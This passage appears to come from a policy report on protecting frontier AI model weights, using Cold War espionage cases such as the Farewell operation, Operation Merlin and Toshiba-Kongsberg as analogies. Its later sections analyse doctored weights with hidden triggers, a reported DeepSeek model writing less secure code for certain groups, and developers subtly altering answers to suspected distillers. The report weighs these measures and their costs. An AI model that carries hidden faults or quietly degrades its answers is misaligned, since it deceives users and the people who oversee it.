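Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It cited RAND's finding that SL5 was not yet possible, and treated strong protection against states as more than it could achieve alone. Version 3.3, from May 2026, kept this approach. The company now publishes a roadmap of its safety goals, which includes research into more ambitious security.

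Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends roughly SL2 for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. It recommends SL3 for models that could substantially speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. The company addresses these recommendations to all frontier developers, because good security at one company achieves little if a thief can take an equally capable model from another.

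OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) calls for stronger security controls, including layered defences, restricted access and independent audits, once a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability. OpenAI does not say which of RAND's categories of attacker these controls should stop, which makes its promise harder to compare with the other two. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind promised SL5 in these documents.

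By December 2026, no government or developer had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a frontier model. This is weak evidence that no state has done so, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public.

### The conviction of Linwei Ding

In the best-documented theft from a leading AI company, the thief was an insider and did not take weights. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer charged in 2024, had joined the company in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information and uploaded them to his personal cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. Prosecutors said he wanted to build a start-up in China. The documents concerned AI chips, as Bloomberg Government's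 *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports, and the systems that connect them into supercomputers.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the theft as committed for the benefit of China. American officials called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to Telangana Today's *US jury convicts ex-Google employee of stealing AI secrets for China*.

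The law allowed up to 15 years in prison for each count of espionage and 10 for each count of theft. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

Ding copied files for almost a year while he had legitimate access to Google's systems, which suggests that barriers against outsiders would have done little to stop him. Limiting what each engineer could open, or monitoring uploads more closely, might have helped. His sentence may also do little to deter others. Most of the atomic spies acted out of political conviction and risked long imprisonment or death, but an AI engineer who expects a large payment and a short sentence could be tempted without such conviction.

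Weights might still have been much harder to steal this way, because few engineers need to download a complete model. The known leaks also came through people who had received the weights legitimately. LLaMA leaked after Meta sent it to outside researchers, and in January 2024 an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models.

### Whether to defend against the most capable states

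Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that AI companies should protect their weights from terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders but not try to stop the most capable states. They think trying to shut out a superpower would take years and still fail.

Hendrycks and colleagues also think it would drive away the people who build the models. At most American AI companies, they write, at least a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and many others would have trouble getting a security clearance. If the companies dismissed them, much of this talent would go abroad. The remaining staff would have to move somewhere isolated. They worry more about a public leak, which would give terrorists permanent access to the model, than about theft by a rival state.

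Supporters of stronger security reply that the strictest rules, SL5, would apply only to small groups, and everyone else could work much as they do now. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, told AI Frontiers that most work at an AI company does not require direct access to the full weights. This is a good answer for weights but a less convincing one for insights, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the higher levels to restrict daily work much more broadly. A country that wanted to keep a superpower from learning its methods as well as copying its models would face most of the drawbacks that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

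Cold War history supports the warning that excluding foreigners loses talent. The Manhattan Project depended on scientists who had fled Europe, and a rule against foreigners would have excluded many of them along with Fuchs. It would not have kept out the other three known spies at Los Alamos, who were all born in the United States. In 1955 the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist whom officials suspected of communist ties but never proved to be a spy. He later led the development of China's missiles.

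The record gives less support to the claim that nobody can keep a file from a superpower. The atomic spies show that a state can obtain ideas from a heavily guarded project, but they took what they could remember, sketch or carry on paper. Weights are more like the uranium, and the Soviets got almost none of that. John Walker's case is a reason for caution, because he sold Navy secrets for 17 years by copying codes he had routine access to. A developer can remove that kind of access for most of its staff, but the administrators who maintain the security system will still need some.

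The dispute is also about how much progress security is worth. Suppose a rival is six months behind and would otherwise steal four models a year, which the earlier table put at an average lag of a month and a half. Suppose too that perfect security stops the thefts but slows the owner's research by a fraction s, while the rival keeps advancing at the owner's old pace. After t years, the owner's lead is

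6 − 12st months.

Security leaves the owner better off than the thefts would as long as this is more than 1.5 months, so s must be less than 0.375/t. The owner could accept a slowdown of up to 37 percent for one year, 19 percent for two years or 12 percent for three. On these assumptions, strict security makes most sense if it covers a short and important period or slows work very little. A company also has reason to hesitate because its domestic competitors may not accept the same slowdown.

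Government help could reduce the cost to each company. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would most improve AI security. The respondents' top choice, ahead of every technical measure, was a national policy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Other proposals included having the government share classified warnings with AI companies and pay for protection that no company could justify commercially. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular could profit from some of the recommendations, although it does not sell the top-ranked one, deterrence.

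Supporters also argue for starting early, because new buildings, trusted suppliers and vetted staff can take years to prepare. A government that waits until a model is clearly dangerous may be too late to protect it. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that this preparation would itself alarm rivals.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a related argument about a race in which the first country to build superintelligence could overpower all the others, including those with nuclear weapons. Rivals could keep up by stealing the technology, but if security prevents that, they may attack the project before it is finished, because they have no other way to avoid defeat. Extreme security could also make an attack easier by concentrating the work in a few places.

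This argument depends on assuming that superintelligence would be decisive and that rivals would know this in time. Katzke and Futerman adopt these assumptions to criticise people who want a race, and do not defend them. The argument does not apply to an ordinary frontier model that a rival expects to match within months, since waiting would be much safer than starting a war. A country could also protect its weights without hiding what it was building. Inspectors might confirm a data centre's purpose without copying the models in it, although nobody has yet shown that this would satisfy a frightened rival.

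Cold War history only partly tests whether better security would provoke an attack. The Soviet Union responded to the American nuclear monopoly by building its own bomb rather than attacking. But it had spies, and by the time it knew that the bomb worked, the United States already had one, so an attack could not have prevented it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States was ahead of China, however, whereas Katzke and Futerman expect an attack from a country that is behind. The episode makes sabotage of a rival's programme more plausible, but it provides little evidence about whether better security would provoke it.

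## Giving thieves faulty goods

An owner who expects a theft can prepare a doctored artifact, which is a product, design or file altered to mislead the thief or to fail when used. The CIA supplied such goods to Soviet collectors in the 1980s, and American security agencies now advise AI companies to try something similar on companies that distil their models.

A doctored chip differs from disinformation, which is a false statement meant to change what a rival believes, such as an invented test result for a new aircraft. The chip is a real object that does its damage after someone installs it. A tracing mark helps an owner recognise a copy but does no damage. Mapmakers have added fake streets to their maps for this purpose, and the copied maps are still usable. Sabotaging a rival's own systems, as the makers of the Stuxnet computer worm did to Iranian uranium centrifuges, requires the attacker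 to get inside them, whereas a thief takes doctored goods home.

### The Farewell operation

According to Oleson, CIA analysts spent months trying to work out how to use Vetrov's list of the technology the KGB still wanted. The usual response would have been to expel the Soviet officers. In January 1982 Weiss suggested to William Casey, the director of central intelligence, that the United States leave them in place and supply the goods on their list. The goods would seem genuine on arrival but fail later.

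Casey took the idea to President Reagan, who approved it in a private meeting. Casey then told the secretaries of state, defense and commerce and the director of the FBI, but not Congress or the White House officials who favoured détente. A small task force carried out the plan and avoided senior CIA officials who doubted it. Thomas Reed, who worked with Weiss on the National Security Council staff, later said there were no written records of the deliberations, which is one reason the operation is hard to study.

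The task force compared the Soviet list with applications for export licences and other intelligence to find ways of getting altered goods to Line X. The FBI handled the work inside the United States and the CIA the work abroad, with help from American companies. In one case, which Oleson takes from the historian Derek Leebaert, the president of Texas Instruments let the Soviets intercept a chip-testing machine in Rotterdam. The machine was supposed to work for a few months, to win the buyers' trust, and then fail.

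Weiss reports that altered chips got into Soviet military equipment, that Soviet engineers installed flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, and that defective plans disrupted production at chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon also fed the Soviets disinformation about stealth aircraft, space defence and tactical aircraft. Weiss doesn't name the factories or give dates, and as one of the planners he had an interest in the operation's reputation.

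At least one of the claimed successes does not fit the dates. Weiss writes that the Soviet space shuttle was a design NASA had rejected, and Oleson lists it among the goods the operation supplied, adding that it never flew. But the Soviet government approved its shuttle programme in 1976, six years before the operation began, and the shuttle, Buran, flew successfully without a crew in 1988.

Vetrov stopped meeting his contact in February 1982, a few weeks after Weiss saw Casey and before the first shipments. The CIA therefore worked from a list it could no longer update. This may not have mattered much at first, because unmet Soviet requests usually carried over from year to year.

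Weiss says the Soviets never detected the operation, while Reed says they eventually realised they had been stealing bogus technology. Both could be right about different periods. Oleson reports that Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow inside the CIA and FBI, passed on hints of the operation, but his source is an online documentary.

Feeding false goods to collectors requires leaving the collectors in place, so the deception had to end when Western governments started expelling them. Weiss counts about 200 officers and sources expelled or compromised. Oleson says France expelled 47 officers, other countries expelled another 150 over the next year, and the KGB hurriedly withdrew 200 more.

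The expulsions probably hurt Soviet collection more than the faulty goods did, and are better documented. Weiss goes too far in saying the heart of the programme never recovered. Military intelligence lost fewer people, and the Pentagon's 1985 white paper still counted nearly 300 Line X officers abroad, although that figure may come from Vetrov's older papers.

### The Siberian pipeline explosion

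The best-known story about the operation comes from a 2004 memoir by Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force. In his account, the KGB tried to steal a Canadian company's software to control the pumps, turbines and valves of a new gas pipeline. Before the KGB could take it, the CIA programmed the software to wait, then raise the pressure beyond what the pipe's joints and welds could bear. The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'* reports Reed's claim that satellites detected the resulting explosion. The air defence command NORAD feared a missile launch until Weiss told his colleagues not to worry.

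Reed seems to have got the explanation from Weiss alone. He told Wired that Weiss was his only source, and in a 2004 column that appeared in the Taipei Times, William Safire quotes him as writing that Weiss took another 20 years to tell him why they need not have worried. Weiss died in November 2003, before Reed's book came out. Weiss's own article on the operation mentions the flawed turbines but not pipeline software or an explosion. He may have left them out because they were still secret. The CIA cleared Reed's account for publication, but this shows only that it did not object to his telling the story.

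Wired also reported that NORAD had no record of the event and that a former executive of the software company thought the story unlikely. Former KGB officers denied it, while Weiss's colleagues said it was true. The colleagues' support would be stronger evidence if they had learned of the explosion independently of Weiss.

The dates are also a problem. Reed told an interviewer the explosion happened in the summer of 1982, and Safire put it in June. The National Security Archive's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) puts it around Halloween. Oleson quotes Reed as saying the software ran normally for four or five months. If the CIA needed at least two months after January to alter and deliver it, the explosion could not have happened before July. October fits better than June, but the pipeline to Western Europe was still under construction then, so the explosion would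 probably have been on another line.

Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB in the Tyumen region of Siberia in 1982, thought Reed had misunderstood an accident that April. According to his account in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, builders had laid a pipe across a marsh near Tobolsk without weights to hold it down or a bend to absorb changes in temperature. The pipe rose out of the ground and expanded on a warm day, then shrank and snapped in the cold of the night. The resulting fire was huge and spread to a second pipeline 12 metres away, but nobody was hurt. Pchelintsev said he knew of no other gas explosion in the region that year.

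He had a motive to deny that the CIA had fooled the KGB. But he gave a specific account and blamed Soviet builders, which makes his account more credible than a bare denial. An accident in April would also have been too early to be caused by software that Reagan approved in January and that ran for four months before failing.

Soviet pipelines could cause enormous explosions without sabotage. In 1989 gas leaking from a pipeline near Ufa exploded as two trains passed, killing more than 570 people. Oleson cites an anonymous source who says the 1982 explosion happened when an engineer raised the pressure in a leaking pipe and a passing train ignited the gas. This account is so similar to the Ufa disaster that the source may have confused the two.

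By 2013 the National Security Archive had found no primary source or American government document about the explosion. According to a review in Inside Story of Thomas Rid's book *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, declassified Soviet accounts of computer sabotage do not mention the explosion, and experts thought it almost impossible to hide such code in the simple software of 1982. The lack of contemporary press reports is weaker evidence against it, because the Soviet authorities did not disclose the Tobolsk accident either.

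The CIA probably ran a deception operation, since the trade magazine Aviation Week had reported parts of it by 1986. The explosion is unproven and more likely legend than fact. Writers on AI security should not use it as an example of successful sabotage.

### When suspicion makes theft unprofitable

Weiss thought the scheme would succeed even if a double agent exposed it, because Soviet officials would then distrust everything Line X collected. Suppose each genuine item is worth V to the thief, each doctored item causes a loss of L, and the thief spends c on checking each item. If a share p of the items is doctored and the checks miss them all, the thief's average gain per item is

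(1 − p)V − pL − c.

This is above zero only if

p < (V − c)/(V + L).

With V = 1, L = 9 and c = 0, the limit is 10 percent. An owner who doctored more than one item in ten would make stealing unprofitable, even if most of the goods were genuine. If the thief spent 0.5 per item on checks that failed to detect any faulty goods, the limit would fall to 5 percent.

Checking defeats the scheme when it is cheap and catches most of the faults. If the thief finds and discards a share d of the doctored items, the limit becomes

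(V − c)/(V + (1 − d)L).

| Cost of checking each item, c | Share of faults caught, d | Doctored share above which theft stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 80% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

In the last row the checks work perfectly but cost as much as a genuine item is worth, so the thief gains nothing. According to Oleson, Weiss similarly thought the Soviets would have to test and retest every unit, which would cause delays and quarrels within the KGB.

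To make 10 percent of the hardware faulty, the CIA would have had to plant about 600 pieces a year, since the Soviet programme obtained about 6,000 a year in the late 1970s. Nobody has claimed that the CIA planted that many. But a thief acts on the share it believes is faulty, so a few faulty goods can deter theft if the thief overestimates their number. A few can also be enough if the owner concentrates them among the few kinds of goods that the thief wants most.

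The limit also depends on how the thief plans to use the goods. The loss from a faulty chip in a missile might be 99 times the value of a good one, which would make the limit 1 percent. In an office computer, the loss from a faulty chip might be less than the value of a good one. Soviet officials who learned of the operation could therefore have kept using stolen goods where a failure would do little harm. They could also have relied more on published documents, which the CIA could not easily alter.

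Reed and Safire say that suspicion of stolen technology spread through Soviet industry, and Safire adds that it stopped or delayed the work of thousands of people. Neither cites a Soviet source. Mikhail Leontyev, another KGB veteran, told The Moscow Times that the Soviets already checked their secret purchases thoroughly. Safire writes that the Americans designed the chips to pass those tests. If so, the checks would have added to the cost without catching much. Beria's distrust of the genuine British report on the atomic bomb is better evidence that suspicion can delay a thief.

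### Operation Merlin

In the late 1990s the CIA tried to get Iran to use flawed plans it had prepared for a firing set, the device that triggers the explosives in a nuclear implosion bomb. The operation, codenamed Merlin, became public through a 2006 book by the New York Times reporter James Risen and the trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer convicted of giving Risen information about it.

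The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Leak Trial of CIA Whistleblower Jeffrey Sterling* gives the timetable that emerged at the trial. Work began in the summer of 1996, and reconstructing a working design from intelligence supplied by a Russian source took nine months. Engineers at an American national laboratory then spent eight months adding flaws and testing them. A separate team of American experts looked for the flaws and found only a quarter of them, but still built something workable from the plans in five months. Getting approval took more than another year.

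In early 2000 a Russian émigré, also codenamed Merlin, took the plans to Vienna, where he had trouble finding the Iranians' address, according to AP's *CIA asset 'Merlin' testifies about mission at CIA leak trial*. Porter (2015) notes in *CIA Found No Magic in Operation Merlin* that Iran never responded.

Risen reported that the émigré had spotted a flaw immediately. Dawn's *Book reveals botched plot* summarises his argument that the errors were basic enough for experienced Russian weapons scientists to fix easily. If Iran had found someone to do this, the rest of the plans might have helped it build a bomb. At the trial the prosecution disputed Risen's account. Courthouse News reports that one of the laboratory's engineers called the flaws complex and well hidden, and said Iran's less experienced scientists could never have used the plans to make a working weapon.

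The engineer was defending his own work, and the test by the American experts partly supports each side. The flaws were not obvious, since the experts missed three-quarters of them, but they did not stop the experts from building something workable. A flawed design may therefore do the most harm to a thief with little absorptive capacity, who would have struggled to use a genuine design anyway, and may help a thief skilled enough to repair it. Nobody has shown that Iran used the plans, so it remains uncertain whether they helped or hindered it.

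The plans could also have misled international nuclear inspectors. The arms control blog Arms Control Wonk (2008) asked whether a document in reports about Iran's nuclear work resembled the CIA's design. After the trial, The Jerusalem Post's *CIA sting against Iran's nuclear program could prompt IAEA reassessment* cited a Bloomberg report that the operation might lead inspectors to reassess some of their evidence. An inspector who found a copy of the plans in Iran would struggle to tell whether they were evidence of an Iranian weapons project or only of an American trick.

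### Doctored weights

An AI developer would find it harder to copy the Farewell operation, partly because it would have to guess where to leave the faulty goods. The CIA had a list of what Line X wanted and could study how it bought things. A developer seldom knows which employee or server a thief will use, and a decoy file on one route does nothing against a thief who takes another. A developer that discovered an intruder could try to steer them towards a decoy, but cutting off their access would usually be safer.

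The biggest difficulty is that the thief wants the same file the owner runs. Texas Instruments could alter one testing machine and keep selling good ones to its customers. A developer needs the genuine weights on every server that answers requests, so a thief who reaches one of those servers gets a working model.

In principle, a developer could instead put a fault in the genuine model that would stay inactive in its own data centres and appear only elsewhere. Its customers would then depend on a model whose hidden fault might appear by mistake or be exploited by someone who discovered it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that governments need assurance that their AI systems contain no secret modifications. A developer that deliberately added one would find that assurance much harder to give.

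A separate decoy avoids this risk but creates others. Staff might use the decoy by mistake unless the developer keeps a reliable record of which file is genuine. Banerjee and Aarne recommend detecting swapped weights with checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters it. But a thief who found the developer's list of checksums could use it to identify the decoy.

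A fault also has to go undetected when the thief tests the model. Banerjee and Aarne expect ordinary tests to reveal a fault that simply makes the model less capable. A thief could also send the same questions to the stolen copy and to the developer's public service and compare the answers. Soviet engineers could rarely check an embargoed product against a genuine one so easily. A thief cannot compare answers this way if the developer has not released the model, and unreleased models are the ones most worth stealing.

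Faults that appear only in particular circumstances are harder to find, because testing may not trigger them. A thief could still limit the damage by keeping the model off important networks and having people or another model check its work. These precautions would matter more for a military system than for a chatbot.

The possibility of hidden faults may discourage some uses of stolen weights even if no developer doctors them. Lohn thinks Chinese officials know well that a developer can build a hidden trigger into a model. He cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that a DeepSeek model wrote less secure code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs. But weights can be worth stealing even if the thief never trusts them with anything important. An intelligence service could use them to learn what a rival's secret model can do, or to find software flaws, which it could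 test before relying on them.

Doctored weights could also harm people other than the thief. A criminal group might sell or publish the model, and a hospital or small company might then use it without knowing where it came from. The CIA could expect a doctored turbine to stay in the Soviet Union, but copies of a file can spread anywhere.

Retaliation is the remaining risk. Matt Bivens (2004), in *Farewell Dossier: Wrong in a Big Way*, took the pipeline story as true and called the explosion an act of war. He pointed out that it could have killed people, and that the Soviets might have mistaken it for a nuclear attack or answered with an explosion in the United States. Safire thought the KGB would be too embarrassed to complain, since it would have to admit the theft. A government might stay quiet about a stolen model that worked badly, but probably not about one that disabled its power stations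 or weapons. A rival could also respond by tampering with the data that American companies use for training, much of which comes from the public internet.

### Altered answers for suspected distillers

Developers have more control over a model's outputs than over stolen weights, because a distiller has to get the outputs through the developer's service or a reseller. The developer can give a suspected distiller different answers without changing the model or affecting other customers.

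Anthropic had built a measure of this kind into Claude Code, its programming tool. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported in March that the company had accidentally released the tool's code. *Claude Code Source Leak* (alex000kim, 2026), by a programmer who read the code, describes how the measure, when switched on, adds descriptions of fake tools to the instructions the model receives. Anyone who recorded these exchanges to train a competing model would also train it on tools that do not exist.

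The code could also replace some of the model's text with summaries, which withholds information rather than falsifying it. At the time of the leak, this applied only to Anthropic's own staff. alex000kim thought a serious distiller could easily avoid both measures and that Anthropic's real protection was probably legal. The code does not show how often the company used the fake tools or whether they ever damaged a competitor's model.

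Lohn thinks Chinese developers would have noticed the measure when they studied the leaked code. The leak is therefore a partial test of Weiss's claim that exposure does no harm. Exposure helps the owner most when the thief learns that some goods are faulty but not which ones. If distillers concluded that any answer from Claude might be false, Anthropic gained something. But the leak also showed them exactly what to look for, so they could remove the fake tools and trust the rest.

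In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended the general approach to all American AI companies. Their advisory says developers should "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to reduce what the distillers gain. It also says the Chinese companies use sophisticated tests of answer quality to detect such countermeasures, and automatically switch to another source when a developer blocks them.

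The formula suggests that altered answers will deter distillers less than faulty chips might have deterred the Soviet Union, because one bad example among millions does much less damage than a failed turbine. If a bad answer does as much harm as a good one does good (V and L are both 1), unchecked distillation is worthwhile until half the answers are bad. Checks that caught 80 percent of the bad answers, at a cost of 0.1 per answer checked, would raise that limit to 75 percent. A distiller can check many programming and mathematics answers automatically, so altered answers should work better in subjects where judging quality takes an expert. However, the formula treats each bad answer as a separate loss, so it would understate the damage if a small number of them could give a model a lasting fault.

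Developers will also sometimes suspect the wrong customers. Suppose 100 of a developer's 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and its detection system flags 95 percent of the distillers and 1 percent of the honest customers. It would flag 95 distillers and 999 honest customers, so 91 percent of the accounts receiving altered answers would belong to honest customers. The developer could flag fewer of them by requiring stronger evidence, but it would then miss more distillers. Honest customers who were flagged might never find out, because the alterations are meant to be hard to notice.

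If a developer managed to put a subtle fault into a Chinese model through altered answers, some of the people relying on that model could be Americans, because US companies use Chinese open-weight models.

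## Sharing with allies

A government that shares a secret with an ally relies on the ally's security as well as its own. The ally may vet people less carefully, its companies may profit from selling to a rival, and joint work gives more people access to the same buildings and documents. All three problems led to serious leaks during the Cold War and could affect model weights.

### British vetting and the atomic spies

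Klaus Fuchs reached Los Alamos on a British security clearance. He had fled Germany in 1933, and the next year the German consul in Bristol reported that he was a communist. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave the report little weight because it came from the Gestapo. In 1941 the physicist Rudolf Peierls needed a good theorist for the British bomb project and hired Fuchs. MI5 reviewed Fuchs several times but found no sign that he was still politically active, and he became a British subject in 1942.

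Fuchs went to the United States with a British scientific mission in late 1943. General Groves asked whether the British had investigated its members, was told that they had, and did not repeat the checks. An MI5 officer advised against mentioning Fuchs's politics to the Americans. Groves later wrote that he could hardly have avoided the mistake without taking over Britain's security, which would have insulted the British.

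American vetting missed Theodore Hall, so it might have missed Fuchs too. The Fuchs case is therefore weak evidence that British checks were worse. It does show that the owner of a secret may find it awkward to apply its own standards to an ally's staff, even when it doubts the ally's standards.

Alan Nunn May, another British physicist with a communist past, worked on reactors at a joint laboratory in Montreal. In 1944 he visited the American reactor laboratory in Chicago several times. Groves did not suspect May, but he refused a further visit because May had already learned more there than any of his British colleagues. This ordinary limit on access probably protected more information than the vetting did.

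Investigators found May by luck. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in September 1945 with more than a hundred documents about a Soviet spy network in Canada. The documents led investigators to May, who had returned to London. He confessed, and in May 1946 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

### Toshiba, Kongsberg and quieter submarines

The Japanese and Norwegian companies that sold the Soviet Union its propeller-milling equipment did it for the business, not as spies. In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four large milling machines for about $17 million, and told the Japanese trade ministry that the machines were a simpler type that CoCom allowed. Kongsberg, which supplied the computer controls, was Norway's main weapons manufacturer and largely state-owned, so even close ties to an allied government did not prevent the sale.

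A former employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985. The Japanese authorities at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denial. In 1988 a Japanese court gave two of its managers suspended sentences and fined the company two million yen, or about $16,000. The fine was roughly a tenth of one percent of the contract's value, too small to deter such sales on its own. The US Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine for three years.

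How much the machines quietened Soviet submarines is disputed. Pentagon officials blamed them for the loss of an advantage that would cost billions of dollars to regain. Critics pointed out that the Victor III submarines of the late 1970s were already quieter than earlier ones. The first of the very quiet Akula class was launched in 1984, which left little time for new machines to influence its design. Norwegian police also found that companies in other Western countries had sold the Soviet Union similar equipment since the 1970s. Propellers are only one source of a submarine's noise, and Soviet designers were also learning to isolate pumps and gears from the hull.

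The machines probably helped the Soviet Union make quiet propellers in quantity more than they helped it make the first ones. They could still have mattered a great deal. In the simplest model of how sound spreads through water, each reduction of 6 decibels halves the distance at which sonar can hear a submarine. If Soviet submarines became 18 decibels quieter and the machines accounted for only 6 of those decibels, then without the machines American sonar could have heard the submarines from twice as far away.

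The 1987 National Academies panel thought that losing a few units of most products had little military importance, but it made an exception for what it called keystone equipment, which helps a factory produce large quantities of something else. The Toshiba machines fit that description, and so do weights, since a thief with a single copy can run the model on as many chips as the thief has.

### Khan and the centrifuge designs

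In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to enrich uranium together through a company called Urenco. Urenco used gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin fast enough to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner.

Khan had only a limited clearance, but he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo soon after he started. In late 1974 his employer, FDO, sent him there for 16 days to help translate German documents on a more advanced centrifuge, because the plant needed someone who understood both German and the metallurgy. A Dutch colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious and warned his superiors. FDO moved Khan to less sensitive work in 1975, and that December he left for Pakistan with centrifuge designs and the names of companies that supplied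 the parts.

A Pakistani engineer got access to German centrifuge designs because the documents had reached another partner's plant, which used a contractor's staff. None of the three governments had decided to show him the designs. Each step was reasonable by itself, but the governments could not easily see how many people had access under the whole arrangement.

Pakistan still needed years to build and operate the centrifuges. The list of suppliers may have been almost as useful as the drawings. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. An owner that shares technology therefore has to consider that a thief might pass it on to others, especially if the technology is a file that costs almost nothing to copy.

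### What the allies contributed

The same alliances produced large benefits. The British report of 1941 helped convince American leaders that an atomic bomb was feasible. About two dozen British scientists later worked at Los Alamos, where James Tuck suggested the explosive lenses that shaped the blast in the plutonium bomb. Even Fuchs did useful calculations on implosion. Groves, who usually played down the British contribution, thought that without Britain's interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima.

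France similarly gave the United States the Farewell papers. The National Academies panel found that many illegal diversions, perhaps most, took place outside the United States and often involved goods made elsewhere, so an American embargo could not have worked alone.

Richard Mueller, a West German dealer, at one point had more than 75 front companies in Western Europe and the United States. In 1983 he tried to send the Soviet Union seven large American VAX computers, which were useful for designing microchips. Officials in West Germany and Sweden, which was not a member of CoCom, seized much of the shipment, but some of it got through. The panel also reported that customs enforcement varied between members, so much of the embargo failed in the allied countries it depended on.

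### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The United States once tried to remove these risks by ending cooperation. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Quebec in 1943 to share work on the bomb, and in 1944 they privately agreed to keep cooperating after the war. Hardly anyone in Congress knew about either agreement when Senator Brien McMahon introduced an atomic energy bill in December 1945.

The bill was mainly meant to put atomic energy under civilian control, and its first version encouraged sharing basic scientific information. In February 1946 the Canadian spy case became public while a Senate committee was revising the bill. The final version strictly controlled nearly all information about atomic weapons and the production of fissile material, and prevented the government from sharing it with Britain. Truman signed the bill on 1 August.

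Gouzenko's defection strengthened the case for secrecy, but many Americans also wanted to keep their atomic monopoly. In April 1946, before the McMahon Act passed, Truman refused to help Britain build production plants. McMahon later told Churchill that there would have been no act if he had known about the Quebec agreement.

Britain had to repeat work that the United States had already done. The break also hurt the United States, because a 1946 arrangement entitled Britain to half of the uranium from the Belgian Congo. In January 1948 Britain let the Americans have the Congo's output for two years and gave up the veto it had gained at Quebec over use of the bomb. In return it received information on a limited range of subjects. The two countries were discussing much closer cooperation when Fuchs's arrest in February 1950 ended the talks. Broad cooperation on weapons resumed only in 1958,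 after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

The act came too late to protect the wartime bomb design, which Fuchs and Hall had already passed on. It did limit what Fuchs could learn about newer American work after he returned to Britain. But it left gaps, because Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who spied for Moscow, was until 1948 a secretary of the joint committee that dealt with atomic policy in Washington. Cutting off an ally therefore improved security somewhat, but much less than it would have before the spies arrived.

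### Giving an ally the file or the answers

An AI developer can often help an ally without taking these risks with its weights. An ally that receives the weights can run, copy and retrain the model without permission. The developer can instead keep the weights at home and let the ally send requests to the model, so the ally never has the weights. It could also run a sealed copy in a data centre in the ally's country.

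| Arrangement | What the ally can do if the owner withdraws | What a thief could take in the ally's country |
|---|---|---|
| The ally holds the file | Keep running, copying and retraining the model | The weights |
| The owner runs a sealed copy in the ally's country | Take over the building, though perhaps not the model | The weights, if the protection fails |
| The owner answers requests from home | Nothing | The ally's requests and the answers |

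During the Cold War, countries could seldom let allies use a technology remotely instead of handing it over, because most technology was useful only where it was. A Japanese shipyard could not cut a propeller by remotely operating a milling machine in Ohio. Allies that wanted to make radar sets or jet engines needed the drawings, the tools and people who knew how to use them, and spies could reach all of these.

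Uranium enrichment was a partial exception. The United States kept its enrichment plants at home and sold the enriched uranium to allies as reactor fuel, which gave them the product without the technology. But European governments did not want to depend on one supplier, which was one reason they set up Urenco. In 1974 the United States stopped taking new orders because its plants were fully booked, which suggested the Europeans had been right to worry.

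The centrifuges whose designs A. Q. Khan took existed partly because allies wanted an alternative to the American uranium enrichment service. A developer that lets allies query its model but doesn't share the weights may likewise prompt them to build their own models, which they might protect less well. The American weights would be safer, but a rival could still gain by stealing an ally's model if it was good enough.

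### Copies in data centres abroad

Developers have reasons to store weights abroad despite the risk. Customers get faster responses from a nearby copy, some governments require sensitive data to stay in the country, and the Gulf states have offered land, electricity and money.

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would operate the data centres. That November the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips. It made the sales conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, but published few details.

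Those approvals cover chips, and a company can use chips abroad without putting its best model on them. If it does put the weights there, their security depends partly on local guards, technicians and suppliers. G42 agreed to give up its Huawei equipment and its investments in China before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. As with Toshiba, commercial interests can change a host's behaviour in either direction, and those interests may change again if a Chinese customer offers more.

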